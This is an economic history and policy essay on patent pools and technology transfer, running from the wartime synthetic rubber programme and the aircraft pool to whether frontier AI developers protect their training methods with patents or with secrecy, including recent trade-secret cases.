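The aircraft pool had required nothing like this, apart from the sale of plans for a particular model. The companies were also much better prepared than the American dye makers of 1919. They were large firms that already worked with rubber or oil, so they knew enough to use what they received. In 1938 and 1939, German experts had brought them tyre-test data, compounding techniques and finished tyres, because Standard and IG Farben wanted to create a market for the product. But the companies lacked experience of running the new processes on a vast scale.

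Solo thought the exchange of information worked well enough among the few big companies but very badly for newcomers. To request information, a company had to know that another company had it and justify the request. Requests went to one part-time technical adviser, who was the Rubber Reserve Company's entire technical staff and also arbitrated patent disputes and helped run a research institute in Pittsburgh.

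The royalty on butadiene and styrene made things worse by giving companies a financial reason to avoid their rivals' best ideas. At an eighth of a cent per pound, a plant making 100 million pounds of butadiene a year would earn a royalty of $125,000. The company kept that money if it used only its own methods, but it might owe a rival some or all of it if it switched to the rival's better patented process. The switch might cut the plant's costs, but the government was paying those anyway.

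Production started badly and then grew fast. In 1943 the United States made 217,235 tons of synthetic rubber, little more than a third of the official target. Butadiene output more than tripled the next year, and by the middle of 1944 manufacturers had more synthetic rubber than they could use. Solo judged the programme a failure by its own targets, but blamed the delay mostly on poor planning and on shortages of equipment, materials and workers, especially where rubber competed with aviation fuel. The programme still went from a patent agreement to a surplus in two and a half years, which is quick compared with the decade that American firms spent on Haber-Bosch.

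The programme's record on invention is more disputed. Morris (2017), in a history of the government-funded research from 1942 to 1956, concludes that the collaboration improved existing products but failed to create new ones, and that vigorous competition would have done more for innovation. Solo also found that companies had little incentive to invent, but for a different reason. The royalty stayed the same whether a company developed a better rubber or did nothing, and research contracts paid for effort instead of results.

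If Morris is right, sharing itself was the problem and any similar scheme would run the same risk, whereas if Solo is right, a government could keep the sharing and pay for results. We can't tell from the rubber programme which explanation is correct, because the companies shared their technology and received these undemanding payments at the same time. I think Solo's explanation is more specific, since he identifies who would have lost money by doing what. It also fits his other complaint, that the companies shared too little.

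### Covid-19 vaccines

In October 2020 the American company Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic lasted. Its vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The body's cells follow these instructions to make a piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. The promise gave other companies much of what a compulsory licence would have, without a government order. In March 2022 Moderna made the promise permanent for 92 poorer countries, which did not include South Africa.

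Moderna did not offer to teach anyone how to make the vaccine. In June 2021, the WHO announced that it would support a centre in South Africa to develop mRNA production and teach the methods to manufacturers in other countries. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, would do the development work. The WHO hoped an experienced manufacturer would help, which would have saved a great deal of time, but neither Moderna nor its main competitors agreed.

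Afrigen therefore worked around them. Researchers at Stanford University had already published the genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine, and scientists had written extensively about mRNA. Scientists at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg helped with the early work, and mRNA specialists abroad advised. In February 2022, less than eight months after the WHO's announcement, Afrigen said it had made its own version of the vaccine in the laboratory.

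After producing a laboratory batch, Afrigen still had to make the vaccine consistently in larger quantities, satisfy regulators and test it in people. Meanwhile, demand for Covid-19 vaccines collapsed. At the end of 2024, more than three years after the centre's launch, no regulator had approved a vaccine from the programme, and its partners were turning to other diseases, such as tuberculosis. Their best hope was to use the skills they had learned on a product that was still in demand.

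### Why did some transfers work better than others?

The recipient's own expertise seems to matter more than how much technology it receives. Winthrop had the patents and the machines but no staff who understood them, and it made no progress until it reached a deal with Bayer. The American rubber companies began with a borrowed German invention and their own experienced engineers, and within three years they were making more than the country could use.

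Recipients also needed access to people who had done similar work. Du Pont hired them, British firms visited them and Afrigen found them in universities. Even so, the rubber agreements show that a duty to share information can fail if companies lose money by using what they learn.

Having a market for the product also helps. The American government bought the rubber and paid for the factories, so companies could afford to keep going while they learned. Tariffs protected the dye makers from German imports. Afrigen solved much of the scientific problem, but by then the market for its vaccine was disappearing.

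Winthrop's experience suggests that the original owner has to cooperate, but Afrigen got a long way without Moderna. This is probably partly because Afrigen could draw on published science and outside experts, while German firms in 1919 had kept much more of the relevant knowledge to themselves. The comparison also makes Afrigen look better than it should, because Winthrop was trying to sell 63 drugs and Afrigen's early success was a laboratory batch of one vaccine. If both are judged by commercial production, Afrigen had not succeeded by the end of 2024.

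The evidence on invention conflicts too. German firms patented more inventions after the United States licensed their patents to competitors, but Morris thinks sharing held back new kinds of rubber. Differences in competition could explain both results. American licensees gave German firms new rivals, while the rubber companies worked for a single customer that covered their costs. This is only a guess from two cases, and the results are hard to compare because patent counts can rise without anyone creating a new product.

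British industrialists in 1946 found detailed reports inadequate, yet Moser and Voena found that licences to far less informative patents led to a lasting rise in American invention. The results differed largely because the British firms wanted to start production soon, while the American firms had most of a decade to experiment, hire and make mistakes. A government that can wait that long may benefit considerably from licensing patents alone, provided the technology is not changing quickly.

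## Do patent pools raise or lower innovation?

Economists understand fairly well how patent pools affect prices, but they disagree about how pools affect invention. Members of a pool go on inventing and may have to share what they invent next, so a pool can change how hard they try to invent. By contrast, when the United States licensed German chemical patents, American firms got a fixed stock of old inventions from owners who had no say.

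### When two owners charge too much

The standard argument for pools comes from the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 considered a brass maker that had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. If either seller raises its price, people buy less brass and the other seller loses sales too. Neither seller takes the other's loss into account, so brass ends up more expensive than if one company sold both metals, and the two sellers earn less in total. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) applies the argument to patents.

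Suppose a product needs two patents, one owned by A and the other by B, costs nothing to make, and sells Q = 100 − P units at a price of P. Competition between manufacturers keeps the price equal to the sum of the two patent fees. If B charges b, A maximizes its earnings, a × (100 − a − b), by charging a = (100 − b)/2. B sets its fee the same way, and both formulas hold only when each owner charges 33.3. The product then sells 33.3 units at a price of 66.7, and each owner earns about 1,111.

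Neither owner gains by cutting its fee alone. If A cut its fee to 25, sales would rise to 41.7, but A's income would fall to 1,042 while B's rose to 1,389. A pool that sets one fee for both patents would charge 50 and sell 50 units. It would earn 2,500, or 1,250 for each owner, so both owners and buyers would be better off.

The problem gets worse as the number of owners grows. With nine essential patents, each with a different owner, the same product would cost 90 and sell only 10 units. Shapiro shows that, in general, N separate owners produce a markup N times a single monopolist's, for a given sensitivity of demand to price. He cites the 1917 aircraft pool as a good example of the remedy, and it fits reasonably well because an aircraft builder faced demands from both Wright-Martin and Curtiss.

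If everyone gains from a pool, the patent owners should not need a government to push them into it. Barnett makes this point and, from a survey of more than a century of pools and cross-licences, argues that companies usually arrange such deals themselves. But they still have to agree on how to divide the gains. In the example, the pool adds only 278 to the owners' joint income, and either owner can block it by demanding too much. Bittlingmayer compares the aircraft pool to the compulsory purchase of land for a road, which stops the last landowner from holding out for a very high price.

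### Which pools harm buyers?

The result reverses if a manufacturer needs only one of the two patents. Separate owners would then undercut each other until the fee fell to zero, but a pool would still charge 50.

| What the product needs | Who sets the fees | Price | Units sold | Owners' total income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both patents | Separate owners | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| Both patents | A pool | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
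| Either patent | Separate owners | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Either patent | A pool | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

Economists call patents that people use together complements, and patents that can replace each other substitutes. A regulator could not tell which kind the pool held from its price and income alone. Many real patents fall in between. Lerner and Tirole (2002) point out in *Efficient Patent Pools* that the same two patents can be complements when fees are low, because users take both, and substitutes when fees are high, because users take only one.

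Lerner and Tirole suggest a test that doesn't require classifying the patents. The regulator requires that every member be free to license its own patents outside the pool, which undermines only the pools that harm buyers. In the last row of the table, each member gets 1,250 from the pool. If one of them offered its patent separately for 49, it would sell 51 units and keep 2,499. The other member would have to respond, and the pool's price would collapse. In the second row, nobody wants one patent without the other, and the owners would earn less by selling separately, so the freedom to do so makes no difference.

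The independent-licensing test is less reliable with more than two patents. One patent out of twenty may be worth too little to draw users away from the package, so a harmful pool can survive unless several members offer separate licences together. Of 63 historical pools in a sample that Lerner and Tirole cite, 44 per cent allowed independent licences. The aircraft agreement also let members license outsiders, but not on better terms than other members received.

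Regulators have found the distinction hard to draw. In 1997 the US Justice Department cleared a pool for MPEG-2, a standard for compressing digital video. The following year the Federal Trade Commission challenged a pool for laser eye surgery, which then dissolved. Joshua Newberg, who had worked on the commission's case, later wrote that the eye-surgery pool might have been good for competition. A technical standard makes the distinction easier to draw because it defines which patents a manufacturer needs. In *Blunt Machetes in the Patent Thicket*, Clarkson and Newberg (2017) report that searches had found only five surviving pools not based on a standard.

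### Why might members invent less?

The discussion so far has assumed that the patents already exist. A pool might encourage new research, because members have less reason to fear lawsuits and can build on each other's work cheaply. It might also discourage research, because a member that pays for an invention shares the benefit with companies that did not.

Lerner and Tirole analyse one kind of research that a pool clearly stops. Suppose both patents are needed and owner A could develop a substitute for B's. Without a pool, success would drive B's fee to zero. A could then charge 50 and earn 2,500 instead of 1,111, so the research is worth doing if it costs less than the difference, 1,389. Inside the pool, the product already sells for 50 and brings in 2,500, so the substitute would add no revenue.

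This research would have been a waste, because buyers pay 50 either way and the pool saves the cost of inventing the same thing twice. A fall in invention after a pool forms may therefore be partly harmless. However, in this model A's substitute is exactly as good as B's patent. Companies that try to get around a patent sometimes find something better, and then the pool would deprive buyers of an improvement.

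Of the 63 pools in the sample, 46 also required members to hand over future related patents. This requirement weakens the incentive to invent, but it also protects members from one another. Suppose B obtains a third patent that the product now needs and keeps it out of the pool. By Lerner and Tirole's formulas, the pool would charge 40 for the first two patents and B would charge 20 for the third. B would earn 1,600, including its half of the pool's income, while A would earn 800. If A expected this, it might refuse to join the pool.

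### What happened in other industries

The first American patent pool covered sewing machines and lasted from 1856 to 1877. Lampe and Moser (2009), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found that patenting slowed as soon as the pool formed and recovered only after it ended. They saw the same pattern in how many stitches a machine could sew per minute, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to apply for a patent. The evidence comes from a single industry, and the pool's two decades included the Civil War, so other causes are possible.

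The result fits the simple theory poorly, because nine of the pool's patents were complements that a company needed to build an up-to-date machine, and the pool cut the fees for using them. But outsiders paid more than members and were more likely to be sued. New firms tended to enter with inferior kinds of machine that avoided the pool's patents.

*Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2013) examines pools in 20 industries during the 1930s, when the New Deal had relaxed antitrust enforcement. It uses 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948, sorted into the patent office's narrow technical categories. Of these categories, 433 contained at least one pooled patent. Another 828 contained none, but patent examiners had marked them as closely related. The study compares how patenting changed in the two groups after each pool formed.

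Patent applications in a category fell by 14 per cent for each additional patent in that category that a pool included. The decline was gradual and became clear after six years. When Lampe and Moser gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, the fall was 11 per cent, which suggests that some of the missing patents were minor. Applications also fell somewhat in the related categories used for comparison, so the estimates may understate the effect.

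Almost all of the decline was in technologies that the members had been competing to improve before they pooled their patents. In an earlier draft, Lampe and Moser describe these as fields where the pool combined substitutes. In the film industry, for example, Eastman Kodak and Technicolor were each working on a cheaper way to shoot in colour in the early 1930s. They pooled their patents in 1934, and the work slowed down.

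These pools faced few legal restraints. Some members agreed to divide markets or to defend their patents jointly in court, which put outsiders at a disadvantage. A glassware pool that the Supreme Court later condemned set production quotas. Part of the 14 per cent may therefore reflect the harm done by cartels, and a supervised pool might do better.

The evidence on more recent pools is mixed. Lampe and Moser's survey cites Joshi and Nerkar (2011), who found that innovation in optical disc drives fell by about as much as it had in sewing machines. Another account suggests that innovation increased in the compact disc industry. When IBM contributed patents to a pool for open-source software, slightly more firms entered the relevant fields.

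The Medicines Patent Pool differs from other patent pools in that it exists to supply outsiders. It obtains licences from drug companies and passes them on to generic manufacturers, which sell the drugs in poorer countries. Galasso and Schankerman (2021), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, found that licensing rose sharply when a patent entered the pool, but the effect on sales was much smaller. Wang (2022), in *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, found an increase in the supply of generics and in clinical trials. The drug companies earn most of their money in rich countries, where the licences do not apply, so the pool puts little of their reward for inventing at risk.

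Court-ordered licensing produced a similar contrast between insiders and outsiders. In 1956 the Bell telephone company settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in invention by other companies, but only outside telecommunications. It found no effect in telephone equipment, where Bell remained dominant and could still keep rivals from selling their products, even though they could use its patents.

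### Did the aircraft pool protect its members from competition?

The aircraft pool was one of the pools that claimed future inventions, and members paid royalties only on exceptional ones. An invention qualified if it did something previously unknown, made a wanted idea commercially usable for the first time, was "of striking character" or departed radically from earlier practice. A high purchase price or development cost could also justify a payment.

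Three arbitrators decided which patents qualified and what members would pay, and nobody could appeal their decisions to the courts. The association's board appointed one, the member making the claim appointed another, and those two chose the third.

The agreement covered 750 patents in 1935, and members had taken 159 of them to arbitration since 1929. The arbitrators refused payment for 87, made cash awards for 51, and apparently had not decided the other 21. Awards therefore went to just over a third of the decided claims and to fewer than 7 per cent of the pool's patents. The sums were also small. Of the $4.36 million in royalties that members had paid by 1933, everyone except the Wright and Curtiss companies shared $360,000.

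The Justice Department thought such terms gave companies less reason to innovate. In a 1973 speech, Donald Baker, an official in its antitrust division, called the aircraft pool "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". A company that falls behind its rivals normally loses sales until it catches up. In the pool, it could use their patented improvements immediately, usually for free, which reduced both the risk of falling behind and the profit from getting ahead. The department's 1972 suit claimed that the industry would have done more research without the agreement.

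The economist Floyd Vaughan, an earlier critic, had also argued that sharing every patent removed each member's incentive to make basic inventions. But officials investigated the pool repeatedly between the wars and cleared it, and a 1935 presidential report called it "the very antithesis of monopoly". The members settled the 1972 case, so no court fully tested the charge.

Bittlingmayer accepts that free access to rivals' patents reduces the incentive to make patentable inventions, other things being equal, but doubts that it held the industry back. Members could still compete on price, new models and everything the pool left out, including engines, and they evidently did. Douglas built none of the aircraft in American passenger airline fleets in 1932, 93 per cent in 1944 and 27 per cent in 1965. Boeing's share fell from 19 per cent to less than 1 per cent and then overtook Douglas's. Over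 the same decades, airliners' cruising speeds rose from under 200 miles an hour to over 500.

Bittlingmayer also explains why companies might share patents freely without any plan to slow research. Suppose that, when firms charge royalties, a patent's owner collects three-eighths of its value to other companies, the users keep three-eighths, and the remaining quarter is lost because the fee deters some users. A firm whose patents are worth $100 to others would collect $37.50. If every firm shared freely, it would lose that income but keep the full value of the others' patents instead of three-eighths. It would gain if those patents were worth more than $60 to it. Companies that make similar, complicated products could easily meet this condition. A firm with an unusually valuable invention would receive royalties set by arbitration, so it would not regret joining.

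This account convincingly explains why the firms joined, but its evidence on progress is weaker. The industry improved quickly, but it might have improved faster without the pool, and Bittlingmayer has no comparison industry to test this. From 1968 to 1972, pool patents made up only 7.8 per cent of new American aerospace patents, which he takes as a sign that the pool did not dominate the field. But the members included Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, so the low share could also mean that members had little reason to patent, which would support the prosecution.

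Patents may not have mattered much to innovation in aircraft. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, finds little evidence that they strongly influenced its pace in commercial aircraft. Many of the gains came from small improvements to existing models, such as a longer fuselage or better maintenance, and companies rarely patented what they learned. For airliners with two piston engines, the cost of flying one seat for a mile fell from 7.5 cents in 1933 to 2.2 cents in 1956. Government also paid for much of the research. If Mowery is right, the pool could do only limited harm, because the patented technology it shared mattered less than what companies learned and didn't patent.

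### What happened when designers got to keep their designs?

In the early 1920s the American government went further than the pool and made companies share whole designs. Congress, angry about wartime profits, required the army and navy to put production orders out to competitive bidding. The company that had designed an aircraft received a small fee and had to give a prototype and a set of designs to whichever company won the order.

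The company that designed an aircraft often lost the contract to build it. The War Department bought a bomber design from the Glenn L. Martin company and ordered 200 aircraft. Martin's bid included the cost of its design work, so Curtiss could undercut it. Martin later undercut Curtiss by offering to build a navy scout-bomber that Curtiss had designed for $23,000 each, when Curtiss had asked for $32,000. Curtiss lost $180,000 on the design, half of what the pool's lesser patent holders had together received in royalties by 1933.

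The navy did not get a copy of the Curtiss aircraft either. Martin complained that the aircraft had arrived without blueprints, but admitted that blueprints would have been useless in his shop. His staff drew their own and built an inferior aeroplane.

In 1926 Congress passed a law with a loophole that let officials negotiate directly with an aircraft's designer. From then until 1934 the army's air arm spent $38 million through negotiated contracts and only $750,000 through competitive bidding. This changed who got to build a design, but the pool and the patent rules stayed the same.

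*Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry* (Hanlon and Jaworski, 2019) uses the change to study invention through performance data instead of patent counts. The data cover American and British fighters and bombers, and the engines that powered them, from 1918 to 1935. One measure for the airframe (the aircraft without its engines) is wing loading, the weight each square foot of wing carries, which rises as designers improve lift and reduce drag. The table shows the paper's estimates for the United States.

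| Measure | Yearly change before 1926 | Yearly change after 1926 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airframes: wing loading | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| Airframes: top speed | −0.1% | 6.7% |
| Engines: power for their weight | 3.9% | −1.0% |
| Engines: power for their frontal area | 13.0% | 7.2% |
| Engines: power for their cylinder volume | 2.4% | 4.3% |

Airframes improved much faster once designers could expect to build what they had designed. The faster improvement is also clear relative to the British trend for top speed, but not for wing loading. Engines did worse on the two measures that Hanlon and Jaworski consider most important. Liquid-cooled engines, which suited fast fighters, fell from 54 per cent of new American engine designs to 11 per cent, while their share of British designs rose slightly.

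Hanlon and Jaworski's explanation is that airframes and engines are complements that the military bought from a roughly fixed budget. When airframe makers gained the power to charge more, less money was left for engines, and engine makers had less reason to invent. This is the brass maker's problem again, except that it affects research as well as price. But civil aviation was growing at the same time, and civil buyers wanted durable engines that were cheap to maintain. Engine makers may have followed that market for reasons unrelated to the 1926 law, and Hanlon and Jaworski do not rule out other causes.

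The results are evidence against the strongest version of the Justice Department's charge. Airframe makers shared their patents throughout, yet progress was slow before 1926 and fast afterwards, so a patent pool did not by itself prevent rapid invention. But the years before 1926 suggest that sharing more than patents may discourage development. The head of Curtiss said that his company and others had cut back their development work once a rival could take both the finished design and the order for it.

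### Why do the studies disagree?

Some of the disagreement is about what pool members owned and who else could use it. In the 1930s, pools did the most damage where they joined companies that had been competing to improve the same technology. The sewing machine patents were complements, but the pool treated outsiders worse than members. The Bell settlement and the German chemical licences gave companies access to inventions they previously couldn't use, and invention rose. The aircraft pool also joined direct competitors, but its fees were low, and even firms outside it could use its patents on government work.

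The studies that found gains from compulsory licensing also looked mainly at inventions that already existed. Forcing companies to license those inventions cannot change the effort that went into them, although it may make companies expect the same treatment in the future. By contrast, a standing duty to share future inventions reduces the reward for work not yet done. The aircraft pool imposed such a duty for 58 years, and its arbitrators did little to soften it.

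How each study measures invention also matters. Members of a pool may patent less because they no longer need patents to threaten each other with, even if they do as much research as before. Performance measures, such as a sewing machine's stitches per minute or a fighter's top speed, avoid this problem but miss other improvements, such as an engine that needs fewer repairs. The sewing machine study found a decline in invention on both kinds of measure, which is stronger evidence than a decline in patents alone.

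### Which of these conditions does frontier AI share?

The strongest argument for pools, that they solve Cournot's problem, applies only weakly to frontier AI. The problem arises when a company needs permission from several owners to make its product. To the extent that AI developers rely on their own secret methods, they do not need one another's permission, so there are no stacked fees for a pool to remove. A pool would still give each developer access to the others' methods.

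Finished AI models are largely substitutes, since a customer can often replace one developer's model with another's. If developers pooled their models and set a joint price, buyers would probably pay more. A government could avoid this by requiring free licences or letting each company set its own prices. Training methods are harder to classify. One company's way of selecting data might work well with another's way of training, which would make the two methods complements. But Gallini (2015) warns that the usual argument for pooling complements can fail when members also have a stake in competing products, as frontier developers do.

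These developers are also racing to improve the same thing, and Lampe and Moser found the largest declines under that condition. A pool limited to the leading companies would resemble those of the 1930s. One that licensed smaller firms and universities would be closer to the Bell settlement, if those licensees had the computers and customers to use what they received.

AI methods change quickly, so a pool that covered only existing ones would soon be out of date. If it also covered new methods, each developer would pay for research that its competitors could use at once. Its position would be closer to that of the Martin company in the early 1920s than to that of an ordinary member of the aircraft pool. Ordinary members shared their patents but, after 1926, could usually count on building their own designs. An AI developer would lose less than Martin did when the order for its bomber went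 to Curtiss, because it would still have its customers and computing capacity. How much research it would cut depends on how much of its income comes from being a few months ahead.

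## Do AI developers protect their methods with patents or with secrecy?

Frontier AI developers patent some of their training methods but rely mostly on secrecy. A pool that shared only their patents would therefore leave out most of what a rival wants.

### What does each choice offer?

A patent lasts twenty years from filing, and its owner can enforce it even against a rival that finds the same method independently. But the patent office normally publishes the application after eighteen months, and the owner cannot sue until the patent issues. Google first applied to patent the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, in May 2017 and received the patent in October 2019. By then OpenAI had built GPT-2 on the design.

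Infringement is also hard to spot. Anyone could look at Curtiss's ailerons, but a company that copies a way of filtering training data does so inside its own data centre, and the finished model may show no trace of it. American patents also generally do not cover training done abroad.

Keeping a method secret costs a company little beyond the price of good security, and the secret never expires. But the law does not stop a rival from discovering the method independently, or from working it out by studying a lawfully obtained product (reverse engineering). The rival might then patent the method, in which case American law protects the first company only if it had been using the method commercially for at least a year before the rival applied.

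Suppose a method is worth $10 million a month to its owner until rivals learn it, and there is a 5 per cent chance of that happening at the end of each month. If the method stays useful for three years, its owner can expect (1 − 0.95³⁶)/0.05, or about 16.8 months of advantage, worth $168 million.

If the owner applies for a patent, it can still keep the method secret until the application becomes public after eighteen months. That period of secrecy is worth about $121 million. If the patent issues after thirty months, it covers the last six months of the method's useful life, when the owner keeps its advantage only if it can catch infringers and beat them in court. If its chance of doing so is one in ten, the patent adds $6 million, for a total of $127 million. The table shows the same calculation, which ignores interest and legal fees, for a method that stays useful for ten years and for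 copying that is easier to detect.

| Method stays useful for | Secrecy | Patent, one chance in ten of enforcing it | Patent, one chance in two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $168 million | $127 million | $151 million |
| 10 years | $200 million | $211 million | $571 million |

With these invented numbers, a patent is much better than secrecy only if the method stays useful for a long time and its owner can see others using it. Drugs meet both conditions, but training methods tend to be short-lived and hidden.

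Surveys of manufacturers from before the AI boom fit this pattern. In the early 1980s, Richard Levin and colleagues asked 650 research executives to rate how well different methods protected inventions on a seven-point scale (*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, 1987). For new production processes, secrecy scored 4.3 and patents 3.5. For new products, patents scored 4.3 and secrecy 3.6, presumably because a company has to show a product to its customers. Being first with an invention scored above 5 for both processes and products.

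Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994 for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). Managers said secrecy had been effective for about 51 per cent of both product and process innovations, while patents had been effective for 35 per cent of product innovations and 23 per cent of process innovations. Drugs and medical equipment were the main exceptions to this pattern.

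Companies kept patenting anyway, often to block rivals or to have something to trade if a rival sued. A training method is a process, so both surveys suggest that AI developers would keep their methods secret and hold some patents for bargaining.

### Can anyone patent a machine-learning method?

American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and much of machine learning is mathematics. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, courts first ask whether a patent is directed to something ineligible, such as an abstract idea. If it is, they then ask whether the patent adds an inventive concept that makes it more than a patent on the ineligible subject matter itself.

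The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, first applied this test to machine learning in April 2025. Recentive Analytics had sued Fox over its patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) explains that the patents failed because they used generic techniques in a particular setting without claiming a specific way to improve those techniques. The court refused a rehearing in July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

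In July 2026 the Federal Circuit invalidated two patents on analysing orthodontic images, in *Dental Monitoring v. Align*. The law firm Sterne Kessler reads the decision as extending the *Recentive* rule to image analysis and neural networks. The decision is nonprecedential, so later panels need not follow it.

Neither ruling bars patents on better ways to train a model. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring (2025), notes that the *Recentive* court suggested improvements to machine learning itself could qualify. The patent office has since taken a generous view of such improvements. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, a panel that included the office's director reversed an eligibility rejection in September 2025 of a Google DeepMind application for a way to teach a model new tasks without losing its ability at old ones. The office later made the decision binding on its examiners, but it does not bind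 the courts.

Doubts about patent eligibility therefore mainly affect companies that apply standard machine learning to fields such as television scheduling or dentistry. Frontier developers work on the training methods themselves, which can still be patented, so eligibility law is a weak explanation for why they patent so little of what they know.

### What patents do frontier developers hold?

In a 2024 report, the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, counted the generative AI inventions in patent filings from 2014 to 2023. The Chinese company Tencent led with 2,074, followed by the insurer Ping An with 1,564 and the search company Baidu with 1,234. Google's parent, Alphabet, came eighth with 443. Meta, which owns thousands of patents in other fields, was not in the top ten.

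These counts are a poor guide to who builds the best models. An insurer came second, and OpenAI was not in the top ten, although it had released ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI received its first American patents only in 2024. Several of them cover features that customers can see, such as inserting text into the middle of a passage or generating an image from a description. Anthropic's patent portfolio is also small.

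Google owns the patents closest to the core of the technology. Its first transformer patent describes a network with two halves, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Many current language models use only a decoder, and Google received a separate patent on that version in 2023. It also has patents on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to help it generalise better, and on a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some parts of a model for each input.

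As far as is publicly known, Google has not sued anyone over its transformer patents. It released early transformer software under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets users of that code use the contributor's relevant patents but ends that permission if they sue over the code. A company that wrote its own version from the published paper cannot rely on that permission. Google might have trouble enforcing the patents, and it has a reason not to try, because Microsoft and other large companies could assert their own patents in return.

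Some developers have promised to limit how they use their patents. In 2013 Google pledged not to assert certain patents against open-source software unless it was attacked first. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use its patents only defensively, but made an exception for anyone whose activity harms OpenAI or its users. A competitor could reasonably worry about how broad that exception is. Meta's licence for its Llama models ends if the user sues Meta for infringement over them. These arrangements already provide part of what a patent pool offers, some assurance against being sued.

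### How much do developers still publish?

For several years developers published many of their methods in research papers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its number of layers, the main sources of its training data and the share of each. OpenAI gave none of these details in its 2023 report on GPT-4 and also withheld the hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Google's 2023 report on PaLM 2 also left out the size of its models, which Google had published for the first PaLM a year earlier.

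Secrecy has spread to research papers too. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the questions and the list of companies.

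Chinese developers have been more open. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the model's size, the number of words and word-fragments it trained on, the design of the network and the computer time used. But DeepSeek kept an important part of its training recipe to itself, because it did not release the training data or describe it in enough detail for someone else to assemble the same collection.

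California now requires AI developers to disclose some information about their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the law and lost. On appeal, the state argues that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

### How well does the law protect a secret?

A company that suspects someone has taken its secrets can sue, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the recent growth in such suits to competition for engineers and the scarcity of other legal protection for AI.

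The best-known suit shows how hard it is to hold a rival company responsible. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI for OpenAI or accepted jobs there. xAI accused one of them, Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to a personal device. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li alleged breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud. A month later, xAI sued OpenAI.

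Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. An order xAI had won earlier also hurt its case. The order barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that Li no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew the job offer. Since Li never started work, xAI could not plausibly say that OpenAI had used anything Li took.

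In its second attempt, xAI pointed to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting. Lin found no sign that the presentation had revealed secrets and dismissed the case for good in June, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Lin wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about past projects, and that a contrary ruling could expose them to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, arguing that the ruling sets "an impossibly high bar", according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

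If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the code. In an earlier dispute, the self-driving car company WeRide persuaded a court by showing that its rival had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a WeRide employee left. An expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. Beck Reed Riden doubts that this argument will work as well for frontier AI, because every developer constantly releases new capabilities and even a model's builders cannot fully explain how it works.

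Another ruling may make such suits harder for owners to win. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the technology company Comet's $40 million verdict against XP Power. The trial judge had told jurors that XP had to prove the supposed secrets could be lawfully discovered or reverse engineered. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the appeals court found this instruction wrong and ordered a new trial.

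Prosecutors did better against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. He copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer for training models. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

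In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended the thefts to benefit the Chinese government or knew that they would. The theft convictions stood, according to Reuters's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year and must pay more than $189,000 in restitution. By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

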